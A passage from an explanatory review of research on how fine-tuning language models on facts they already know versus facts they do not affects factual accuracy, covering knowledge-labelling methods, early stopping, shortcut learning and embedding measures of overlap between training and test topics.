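# Factual accuracy of fine-tuned language models on questions outside their training topics

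## Fine-tuning, factual questions and distribution shift

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation of the words it is given. During pre-training, it learns from an enormous collection of general text and stores many facts, because they make text easier to predict. A stored date of birth, for example, helps it predict the next sentence about a person. During supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example questions with correct answers. These examples often cover a narrow range of topics, but users may ask about anything.

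Research on how fine-tuning affects factual accuracy has concentrated on comparing two copies of the same pre-trained model, one fine-tuned on facts the model could already produce and the other on facts it could not. The first copy usually answers new questions more accurately. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, reported that this advantage shrinks as the test questions move away from the training topics, and nearly disappears on a broad academic exam. How far this result applies to a model in everyday use depends on details of training and scoring.

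### What fine-tuning changes

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrate the two stages of training with a single fact. Their model, Google's T5, learned during pre-training to fill gaps in sentences, and one of the sample sentences gives Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth. In fine-tuning the model receives only the bare question of when Roosevelt was born, so the answer has to come from its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. (Most newer models pre-train by predicting the next word instead of filling gaps. The division into stages is the same.)

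For each fine-tuning example, the model reads a question *q* and assigns some probability to the correct answer *a*. Training nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss

$$L = -\log p(a \mid q),$$

which is about 2.3 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.9. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a training run usually lasts for several.

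The formula does not show what happens inside the model. Raising the probability of a correct answer might store a new fact, or it might make the model better at producing facts it already held. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, mostly supported the second explanation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a literature that still leans that way, in which models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may mainly teach them to extract facts learned in pre-training. If so, a fine-tuning set matters largely because of its effect on questions it does not contain.

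### From a fact to a question

Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple (*s*, *r*, *a*), for subject, relation and answer. The relation is the kind of fact, such as place of birth or capital city. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, the subject is Paris, the relation is location and the answer is France. Each relation has a question template, and replacing [E] with the subject in "Where is [E] located?" gives "Where is Paris located?" One template can produce thousands of questions that differ only in the name.

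A factual question is closed-book when the model has no document to consult. Roberts and colleagues compare the task to a closed-book exam, for which students have to memorise the material beforehand. Gekhman and colleagues also dropped every training example whose subject or answer appeared in the test set, so fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the test facts themselves. A correct answer is either retained from pre-training or a lucky guess.

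### The three datasets

EntityQuestions, the training set in most of the relevant experiments, was introduced by Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They took triples for 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote a question template for each relation by hand. They left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender. A typical question is "Where was Arve Furset born?" (Furset, a Norwegian composer, was born in Askvoll.) The full dataset has 176,560 training questions, according to *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024), plus about 22,000 each for development and testing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses it to fine-tune versions of the open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

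PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), is a similar set of about 14,000 templated questions on 16 relations, also from Wikidata, but its subjects were deliberately chosen to range from famous to obscure, as measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. One example is "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" (Sarajevo). Accuracy depended heavily on popularity. The best GPT-3 model in the study answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly, barely more than much smaller models. The study also found that models can guess the answers for some relations. A model can often infer a nationality from a surname, or say "red" whenever a question asks for a colour, so a correct answer is not always evidence of a stored fact.

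Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, taken largely from practice material for real exams. The sample item in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is a chemistry question about which of four descriptions fits bromine at standard temperature and pressure (the answer is a red-brown volatile liquid). The usual prompt is few-shot, with five solved examples before the question. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses results in that format from 4,272 models and finds much lower accuracy in mathematical subjects such as abstract algebra. Many items in those subjects require calculation, unlike a question about someone's birthplace.

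### Marking the answers

The standard score for open questions is exact match, which counts the model's answer as correct only if it is the same string as the reference answer. Roberts and colleagues first convert both to lower case and remove articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The method is quick and strict, but it sometimes rejects good answers. They checked by hand 150 rejected answers to questions that people had typed into a search engine, and only 62% were clear errors. Of the rest, 20 differed from the reference only in wording, 20 were valid answers missing from the reference list, and 17 were answers to questions that had no definite answer without more context.

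Strict exact match causes less trouble with templated questions. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers to EntityQuestions that it had rejected and found that 90 were wrong. That is good enough for comparing two models that have both learned to reply with a bare name, but comparing a fine-tuned model with the original is riskier because the original may reply in a full sentence. GPT-3 answered the Sokolović question with a sentence that ended in "Sarajevo", which strict exact match would have marked wrong. Fine-tuning may therefore appear to improve factual accuracy partly because it makes replies shorter. PopQA avoids this problem by accepting any reply that contains a reference answer.

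### When training stops

A model trained for too long on a fixed set of examples can overfit, meaning it reproduces the training answers more accurately while its answers to other questions get worse. Experimenters therefore tend to report two versions of each model. For the early-stopped version, they test the model on a separate set of validation questions after every epoch and keep the version that scores best. For the converged version, they continue training until the model has fully learned the examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, after which their model answered every training question correctly. Their early-stopped version came from between epochs 5 and 10. Gong and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on EntityQuestions and treated the end of the run as convergence.

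The validation questions normally resemble the training questions, so the epoch that scores best on them may not be best for unfamiliar topics, as Gekhman and colleagues note about their own results. Gong and colleagues appear to have chosen the early-stopped version using the same questions on which they then report accuracy for familiar topics. That would slightly inflate those scores, but not the scores on other test sets.

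### Distance from the training questions

Distribution shift occurs when the questions a model faces later come from a different population than its training questions. Sciavolino and colleagues built the EntityQuestions dataset to expose a case of this in a search program rather than a language model. The program had learned to find Wikipedia passages for questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and its top 20 passages contained the answer for 80.1% of such questions. On EntityQuestions, the figure fell to 49.7%. An ordinary keyword search, with no training on questions, rose from 64.4% to 72.0%, so the new questions were not harder in themselves. Further training on birthplace questions raised the program's score on those questions from 25.4% to 74.3% but lowered its score on Natural Questions to 62.8%.

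For language models that answer from memory, three degrees of distance are useful:

- **In-domain** questions use the training relations but ask about different subjects. A model that has trained on "Where was [E] born?" meets a new name in the same template.
- **Near-domain** questions use other relations in a similar form, such as "Who founded [E]?" for a model that never trained on founders.
- **Far-domain** questions concern different subjects in a different form, like the bromine question.

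Gong and colleagues trained on 12 EntityQuestions relations and tested at all three distances, which they call in-distribution, near in-distribution and open-world. The in-domain set had 2,000 questions. There were two near-domain sets, one with 3,000 questions on other EntityQuestions relations and one with the 2,858 PopQA questions they had set aside for evaluation. The far-domain set had 50 questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. They checked the order of these distances by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

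PopQA, the near-domain set, includes questions about birthplaces, genres, countries and capitals. All four are among the training relations, so some of its questions differ from the in-domain ones in little more than wording. Moving to MMLU changes the topic, the answer format and often the skill involved, so a result on MMLU alone is not enough to tell which of those changes produced it.

Companies typically fine-tune a model on their own material and hold some back as a test. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-2, an older open model, and questions about a software library's documentation. GPT-4 marked about 80% of the model's test answers correct. But the average test question had a similarity of 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, to the closest training question. The 80% is therefore an in-domain score, and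 the model did worse when the researchers tested its knowledge of the library's new terms in other ways. Customers and employees will also ask questions the test set doesn't cover, some of them unrelated to the library, and this kind of test doesn't measure how accurately the model answers those.

### Accuracy, change and gap

Accuracy, the change in accuracy caused by fine-tuning, and the factuality gap are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Let *A*₀ be the accuracy of the original model, *A*ₖ the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned only on known facts (the known-tuned model), and *A*ᵤ the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts (the unknown-tuned model). The change caused by fine-tuning is *A*ₖ − *A*₀ for the known-tuned model and *A*ᵤ − *A*₀ for the unknown-tuned model. The factuality gap is *A*ₖ − *A*ᵤ, measured in percentage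 points on the same test.

The figures in this table are invented. Accuracies are percentages, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Test set | Original model | Known-tuned | Unknown-tuned | Change, known-tuned | Change, unknown-tuned | Factuality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 30 | 40 | 28 | +10 | −2 | 12 |
| Near-domain | 38 | 45 | 39 | +7 | +1 | 6 |
| Far-domain | 70 | 65 | 64 | −5 | −6 | 1 |

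Both fine-tuned copies become more accurate from the top row to the bottom, and the gap between them falls from 12 points to 1, but neither trend explains the other. Accuracy is highest in the last row because that test is easier for this model, as the first column shows. Fine-tuning of either kind lowered accuracy on that test by at least 5 points, so the small gap does not show that the choice of training facts had stopped doing harm at that distance.

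The algebra makes the blind spot plain. Since

$$A_k - A_u = (A_k - A_0) - (A_u - A_0),$$

the original model's accuracy cancels out, and a gap near zero is compatible with two large gains, two large losses or no change at all. The main accuracy tables in Gong and colleagues list only the fine-tuned copies, so they support conclusions about the gap but not about what fine-tuning did to either copy.

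Multiple-choice scores include correct guesses. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which is 25% for a model that knows nothing and 62.5% for one that knows half. Raw scores on MMLU are therefore not comparable with scores on EntityQuestions, where a blind guess almost never succeeds. Guessing also shrinks differences between models. If two models differ by 12 points in knowledge, they differ by only 9 in accuracy. Under these assumptions, if a gap between two models disappears on multiple-choice questions, guessing could account for only a quarter of it.

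## Sorting facts into known and unknown, and the gap on familiar topics

To compare a model trained on known facts with one trained on unknown facts, researchers first have to find out what the original model knows. They cannot look this up in its parameters, so they ask it questions. Asking once is unreliable because a model may answer correctly after one prompt and incorrectly after another. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues therefore collected 170 answers to every question. Several later studies have used their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), or a simpler form of it.

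### The SliCK procedure

The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of the five sizes of Google's PaLM 2. Nobody had yet fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so Gekhman and colleagues used few-shot prompts to show it the format. For each question they:

1. drew ten random sets of four solved questions on the same relation, and put each set in front of the new question to make ten prompts;
2. recorded the greedy answer to each prompt, which is the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word;
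3. recorded 16 sampled answers to each prompt, for which the model picks words at random but favours the more probable ones;
4. marked all 170 answers by exact match, and worked out the share of correct answers separately for the 10 greedy and the 160 sampled ones.

The two shares place the fact in one of four categories. The last column gives each category's share of EntityQuestions.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example question and answer | Some of the model's answers | Share |
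|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Film director, actor, musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

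For example, each of the ten prompts about Toledo District, in Belize, contains four solved questions about the capitals of other places and ends with "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The greedy answer was Punta Gorda, which is correct, after some prompts and Belmopan, the capital of Belize, after others. If three of the ten answers were correct, the greedy share would be 0.3. Any share strictly between 0 and 1 makes the fact MaybeKnown, whatever the sampled answers were. If all ten greedy answers had been wrong, the fact would have been either WeaklyKnown or Unknown, depending on the 160 sampled answers.

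That last boundary depends on how many answers the researchers collect. Suppose the correct answer has a 1% chance of turning up in each sample, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 160 samples is correct is

$$1 - 0.99^{160} \approx 0.80,$$

so the fact will usually count as WeaklyKnown. With 48 samples the chance falls to 0.38, and the same fact will usually count as Unknown. Some WeaklyKnown facts may also be lucky guesses. The answers about Scott McGrew's work read like a run through common occupations.

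### The two-way rule and balancing by relation

Gong and colleagues also collected 170 answers per question for EntityQuestions, but they labeled each fact only as known, if at least one answer, greedy or sampled, was correct, or unknown otherwise. SliCK has the same boundary but also divides known facts into three categories by degree. In Gekhman and colleagues' counts, about a quarter of the known facts were only WeaklyKnown, so a model tuned on facts labeled known under the two-way rule probably trains on many that the original model could barely produce.

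The rule is looser on the other datasets. Gong and colleagues used three prompts per question for PopQA, but only one prompt and five answers per question for MMLU. On a four-option question, a model that guessed at random each time would be right at least once in 76% of cases, which is enough for the fact to count as known. This affects only the models they trained on MMLU, because those trained on EntityQuestions have labels from the full procedure.

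Other studies use different categories. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three, while *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* keeps only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and discards the two categories between them. Depending on the paper, "known" can mean anything from "correct every time" to "correct once in 170 attempts".

However the facts are sorted, known and unknown facts come mostly from different topics. For PaLM 2-S, 61% of capital-city facts were HighlyKnown and 8% were Unknown, compared with 5% and 53% of birthplace facts. Without a correction, the model tuned on known facts would train mostly on capitals and countries, and the model tuned on unknown facts would train mostly on birthplaces and record labels. Any gap between the two models might then come from the choice of topics.

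Gong and colleagues corrected for this by taking equal numbers of known and unknown facts from each relation, as many as the smaller group contained. Their method would keep 572 known and 572 unknown capitals from the PaLM 2-S counts, and 3,751 of each for birthplaces. For the base version of Llama 3.1, it left 28,337 facts in each training set. Gekhman and colleagues had to match four categories when they compared single categories, so they used the size of the smallest category in each relation and ended up with 6,142 facts per set. This balancing gives the sets the same mix of relations, but the people and places in an unknown set are still likely to be more obscure.

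### Checks on the labels

Fine-tuning on other questions elicited few of the facts labelled Unknown. If the model already held these facts in a form that few-shot prompts fail to elicit, fine-tuning should have elicited some of them. Across all the copies that Gekhman and colleagues trained on a single category or on the natural mixture, accuracy on Unknown test facts never exceeded 3.2%. At early stopping it was below 2%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was at least 95%.

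They also tried a test that takes less compute, which shows the model a question with its correct answer and asks whether the answer is true. When this test and SliCK labelled a similar share of questions as unknown, fine-tuned models could answer far more of the questions this test had labelled unknown. Using fewer than ten prompts in SliCK also put more answerable questions in the Unknown category, which is a reason for some caution about Gong and colleagues' PopQA labels.

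Exact match is another source of error. In Gekhman and colleagues' hand check, it wrongly rejected ten answers, of which six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference. An occasional paraphrase does no harm when there are 170 answers, but a consistent one could cause a known fact to be classified as Unknown. For instance, a model that always answered "Minnesota" when asked where Benedict is would be right, but exact match would reject every answer.

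### Accuracy on familiar relations

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of the model on one category each, and a fifth copy on the natural mixture of all four. They tested the copies on 10,481 questions about other subjects, using the same 12 relations. A third of these test facts were Unknown to the original model, so even a copy that recalled all the others would score only about 67%. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent at early stopping, then at convergence.

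| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

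The Unknown-only copy lost 11.7 points between early stopping and convergence. Most of the loss, 9.4 points, came from HighlyKnown facts, which the original model had produced correctly after every prompt. MaybeKnown facts account for another 4.2 points, and slightly better scores on the remaining questions offset 1.9. These figures weight the change in each category by its share of the test set.

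The copy trained on MaybeKnown facts did best overall, scoring 43.6% and 43.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The copy trained on HighlyKnown facts did less well, mainly because it answered fewer MaybeKnown questions correctly. Training on facts the model recalls only some of the time seems to help it recall similar facts, whereas facts it always gets right leave little room for improvement.

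The gap between the MaybeKnown-only and Unknown-only copies grew from 6.1 points at early stopping to 17.4 at convergence. Both copies saw the same number of examples from each relation, so the gap comes from which facts they were trained on and for how long.

### Why models learn unknown facts late

A separate experiment with mixed training sets showed that Unknown facts had little effect early in training but lowered accuracy later. Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the set fixed and varied the percentage of Unknown facts in it. Accuracy fell as that percentage rose, but this might have been only because the sets contained fewer known facts. The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown facts from each mixture without replacing them and trained again. At early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. At convergence, the smaller sets gave clearly better results, and the improvement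 grew with the percentage of Unknown facts in the original mixture.

The reason is that the model had barely learned the Unknown facts at the early stage, when accuracy on the validation questions peaked. By then it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. The loss function from the previous section may explain the difference. The correct answer to a known question often has a fair probability already, and one adjustment, such as learning to reply with a bare name, can raise that probability for thousands of questions at once. Each Unknown answer needs its own adjustment, because learning where one person was born doesn't help the model learn where another was born.

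*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that as a model learns facts about some people in pre-training, it also becomes overconfident in wrong answers about people it has never encountered. Fine-tuning then has to undo these confident errors before the model can learn the right answers, which takes many steps. In that experiment, performance on the people from pre-training fell quickly while the model was still slowly learning about the new ones. Mixing some of the old facts back in only partly solved the problem. This result is more worrying than the one from PaLM 2-S, because the damage started well before the model had learned the new facts.

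Gekhman and colleagues summarised their own training runs with a linear formula. If *N*ₖ and *N*ᵤ are the numbers of known and Unknown training facts the model has learned so far, and *N* is the size of the training set, then accuracy on familiar relations, in per cent, is roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_k}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_u}{N}.$$

Learning an Unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact raises it. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across epochs and mixtures, though it is less exact at the extremes. For a model that has learned an entirely Unknown training set, it predicts 28.6% accuracy, while the measured accuracy was 25.8%. On relations absent from training, the coefficients had the same signs but were smaller.

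Early stopping prevents most of the harm because it ends training after the model has learned most of the known facts but before it has learned most of the Unknown ones. Most of the remaining 6.1-point gap has a different cause. About 4.4 points come from MaybeKnown questions, on which the Unknown-only copy missed the benefit of useful practice. Its knowledge of HighlyKnown facts is almost intact. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping is harder to apply when a company fine-tunes a model on many tasks together, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

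They also tried changing the answers instead of shortening the training. In a training mixture that was half Unknown, they replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy had fallen from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. With the new answers, it stayed at 61.8% on the questions the model answered, so the harm came from learning the original answers and not from seeing the questions. But the model now left more than 40% of the test questions unanswered. It answered about 36% of all test questions correctly at early stopping and 34% at convergence, less than with the original answers.

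### Popular facts, obscure facts and shortcuts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, reached a similar result without dividing facts into known and unknown. They ranked training questions by how well a model was likely to know the facts, then compared training on the better-known half with training on the lesser-known half. For PopQA and EntityQuestions they ranked by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, and for history questions from MMLU by the original model's loss. Training on the better-known half gave accuracy 7 points higher on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. The models were Llama 7B and Mistral 7B.

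These gaps appeared even though Ghosal and colleagues tuned the learning rate, early stopping and other safeguards against overfitting separately for each training set. Well-tuned early stopping therefore does not remove the whole difference, which is consistent with the gap that remained in PaLM 2-S.

The researchers suspected that training on obscure facts teaches a model to take shortcuts. When asked for the occupation of someone it has learned little about, a model can give a plausible and often correct answer, such as "actor", without using the name. If training rewards this, the model may start to do the same for people whose occupations it has learned.

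Ghosal and colleagues worked out how this could happen in a very small network, with a single layer, that reads a question as two words: the subject *s* and a relation word such as "occupation". The network divides its attention between the two, so more for one means less for the other. They defined the salience of a fact, which is how strongly the name alone points to the answer *a*, as

$$S = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s),$$

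where $\phi$ turns a word into a list of numbers and $W_V$ is the matrix that stores the associations. When a fact has high salience, a training step tends to move attention towards the name. When it has low salience, the relation word is often the better clue, and the step moves attention there instead. Since the same relation word appears in every question about occupations, the shift affects all of them. The network gives a wrong answer once its attention to the name drops to *d*/*S* or below, for some constant *d*, so weakly stored facts fail first. The association remains in $W_V$ throughout, and the network simply stops using it.

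An experiment with Llama 7B tested this using two training sets with the same three relations and the same three answers: USA, soccer and actor. One set had popular subjects, such as the actress Vanessa Angel, whose page had 157,667 views. The other had obscure ones, such as Edwin Wallock, whose page had 68. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to output "actor" would fail. Training on popular subjects gave 44.5% accuracy, and training on obscure ones gave 37.4%. The first model also put more attention on the names in the questions, as the theory predicts. Because the two sets had the same relations and answers, differences in these can't explain the results. Balancing by relation alone would not rule out differences in answers.

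The two training sets gave similar results on the most popular fifth of the test questions but different results on less popular ones. Training on famous subjects was therefore most useful for questions about obscure subjects. The early-stopped copies of PaLM 2-S showed a similar pattern. They all answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown questions correctly but differed much more on MaybeKnown ones. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell to 55.8% only when training continued far past the point where a developer monitoring a validation score would stop.

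On the real datasets, a random half of the training questions worked nearly as well as the popular half, so a moderate number of well-known facts seems to offset the influence of the obscure ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the natural mixture similarly came within 0.1 points of the best copy at early stopping, despite its large share of Unknown facts.

### What later studies reproduced

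Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, partly because the labelling alone took more than 15 million answers, but their main result has since held up on other models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* found the same late decline on known facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and no such decline when the training set contained only known facts. Gong and colleagues found an in-domain gap in all four of their models, wider at convergence than at early stopping. Early stopping removed less than a third of that gap, whereas it removed about two thirds of the gap between the copies of PaLM 2-S trained only on MaybeKnown facts and those trained only on Unknown facts. Its benefit evidently depends on the model and the training set.

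Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided the labelling problem by inventing the facts. They made up 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and continued the pre-training of Qwen 2.5 on biographies of 2,000 of them, leaving the facts about the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on known facts about all four attributes, and other copies on data in which every fact about one attribute was unknown. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model had learned about beforehand. The fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, which is typical in practice, so the damage does not always require the very long training that Gekhman and colleagues used.

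Measurements by Dang and colleagues also support the idea of shortcuts. Models trained on more unknown facts paid less attention to the name in the question, and their accuracy fell too. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, accuracy on the affected attribute fell much less. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone, although the penalty also lowered the accuracy of a model trained only on known facts by 3.67%.

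Dang and colleagues added a finding that the 2024 papers lacked. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones, and either kept or deleted the remaining known facts about that attribute. Deleting them made the damage much worse, even when there were few unknown facts. A small group of unknown facts can therefore do serious harm if the training set has no known facts of the same kind, and a developer cannot detect this problem from the overall percentage of unknown facts. The unknown-tuned models in Gong and colleagues' experiments were trained without known facts for any relation, so their in-domain gap is probably larger than a developer would see with an ordinary mixture of known and unknown facts.

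## Measuring the overlap between training and test topics

Researchers label test questions as in-domain, near-domain or far-domain by judgement. To check the order of these labels, or to plot accuracy against distance from the training topics, they need a numerical measure of topic overlap, which they often compute from embeddings. Because a training set holds thousands of questions, they have to reduce two large sets of embeddings to one score. They can do this in several ways, and the same two sets can look very close or quite far apart depending on the method.

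### From a question to a vector

An embedding model is a language model that converts a text into a fixed number of values instead of generating more text. The widely used model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 splits a question into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a list of 384 numbers for each token based on the surrounding text, and averages those lists. Developers train such models on matching pairs of texts, such as a question and its answer. Training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones, so a question about Arve Furset's birthplace should end up closer to another birthplace question than to one about bromine.

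The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, for example, so their cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. If every embedding is first divided by its own length, all of them become unit vectors, with length 1, and the cosine is simply *u* · *v*.

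### Three ways to compare two sets

Let $a_1, \dots, a_m$ be the unit embeddings of the training questions and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those of the test questions. Their means are $\bar a$ and $\bar b$.

The *centroid cosine* averages each set first and then compares the two averages:

$$C = \frac{\bar a \cdot \bar b}{\|\bar a\|\,\|\bar b\|}.$$

The *mean pairwise cosine* compares every training question with every test question and averages the results:

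$$P = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_i \cdot b_j.$$

The *nearest-neighbour distance* uses only the *k* training questions closest to each test question, a group written $N_k(b)$:

$$d_k(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a \in N_k(b)} (1 - a \cdot b).$$

This gives one distance per test question, and the average of these is the distance for the whole test set. A higher distance means less overlap, whereas a higher cosine similarity means more.

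The centroid cosine and the mean pairwise cosine sound almost interchangeable, but a short derivation shows how far apart they can be. The sums in *P* can be taken separately, so

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i a_i\right)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j b_j\right) = \bar a \cdot \bar b = \|\bar a\|\,\|\bar b\|\,C.$$

The mean pairwise cosine is the centroid cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two sets' mean embeddings. Those lengths are below 1 unless all the questions in a set have the same embedding, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If the means have lengths 0.5 and 0.4 and the centroid cosine is 0.86, the mean pairwise cosine is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.86 ≈ 0.17. Two researchers could therefore correctly report overlaps of 0.86 and 0.17 for the same data if they used different measures.

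The same algebra gives a baseline. A set's mean pairwise cosine with itself equals the squared length of its mean, which is 0.25 for these training questions and 0.16 for the test questions. The test questions are therefore slightly more similar to the training questions, at 0.17, than to one another, so 0.17 is about as high as the score could reasonably be, although it looks low.

Neither kind of averaging reliably detects whether the training set contains anything like a given test question. For example, a training set of two questions, with embeddings that point 60 degrees to either side of some direction, can be compared with an exact copy of itself and with a single new question whose embedding points in that direction.

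| Test set | Centroid cosine | Mean pairwise cosine | Distance to the nearest training question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the training set | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One question halfway between | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The centroid cosine is 1 for both the copy and the unfamiliar question, and the mean pairwise cosine is higher for the unfamiliar question. Only the nearest-neighbour distance correctly ranks the copy as closer to the training set. The example is extreme, but a training set that mixes unrelated topics can have a mean that is close to none of them.

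Nearest-neighbour distance has its own weakness because it depends on *k* and on the size of the training set. With *k* = 2, the distance from the exact copy to the training set rises from 0 to 0.75, because each question's second neighbour is the unrelated one. If a training set has 100 questions about birthplaces among 10,000 others, a new birthplace question will look close at *k* = 100 and much further away at *k* = 1,000.

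### What researchers have measured

Gong and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and reported similarities of 0.86 and 0.82 for their near-domain sets and 0.55 for their far-domain set. They compared each set with the in-domain test questions rather than the training questions. This is a reasonable shortcut because both use the same 12 relations, but the training sets have equal numbers of known and unknown facts from each relation, whereas the in-domain test set is a random sample. The known-tuned and unknown-tuned models also trained on different questions, so each model should have its own similarity score for each test set to show whether one trained on closer material.

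The paper does not state how the researchers combined the vectors, but the derivation above narrows it down. If 0.86 were a mean pairwise cosine, both mean vectors would need a length of at least 0.86, because neither the other vector's length nor the centroid cosine can exceed 1. Two random in-domain questions would then have an average cosine of at least 0.86² ≈ 0.74, even though one might be about a birthplace and the other about a record label. That would be unusually high for this embedding model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which used the same model on medical exam questions, the average cosine between a language model's output and a random other question from the same benchmark was 0.10 for one type of output and 0.21 for another.

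The scores are more likely centroid cosines or similarities to the nearest question. But similarity in Gong and colleagues' theorem about the shrinking gap is the mean pairwise cosine, so the theorem and the experiment probably use different scales.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions and examined how the predictions changed with distance from the training questions. They embedded each question together with its answer options using Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which produces 1,024 numbers per text. For each test question, they calculated the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. This let them compare near and distant questions within a single test set, and they found that what the models' confidence reflected varied with distance.

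Their choice of *k* = 100 makes training sets harder to compare. One of their datasets has about 10,000 questions and another about 100,000, so the nearest 100 questions are roughly 1% of the smaller set but only 0.1% of the larger one. Distances to the larger set would therefore tend to be shorter even if both sets covered a topic equally well.

Other researchers have used the mean pairwise cosine. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, drew 20 training and 20 test examples and averaged the 400 cosines between them. This takes little computation, but with only 20 examples from each set, a few unusual ones can change the result. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, averaged the cosines between different models' answers to the same prompts.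 Porwal and colleagues' similarity of 0.89, mentioned earlier, instead refers to the single closest training question. It is nearly the same as Gong and colleagues' 0.86, but there is no reason to think that the two numbers describe similar amounts of overlap.

### What the score mixes together

An embedding reflects the whole text, so low similarity can come from differences in wording or format as well as topic. A typical EntityQuestions item is a question about who Caitlin Thomas was married to. One MMLU item is a sentence to complete about the order of a cyclic subgroup in algebra, followed by the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on MMLU, they also added an instruction explaining the multiple-choice format. They do not say whether the texts they embedded included the options or an instruction.

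Researchers could easily measure how much each feature contributes. They could embed the MMLU items with and without their options, or rewrite the birthplace questions as multiple-choice items and measure how much closer they move to MMLU. If the rewritten questions moved halfway to MMLU, about half of the measured distance would come from the format and not the topic. Until someone runs such a test, researchers can tell from a similarity of 0.55 that the far-domain set is different, but not in what way.

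Embeddings can also omit answer options by accident. The software cuts off input to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 after 256 tokens, the limit set by the model's makers. In *From Small to Large*, this shortened 229 of the longest questions. Answer options usually come last, so they are cut first, and a set of long questions may have options in some embeddings but not in others.

### What the score leaves out

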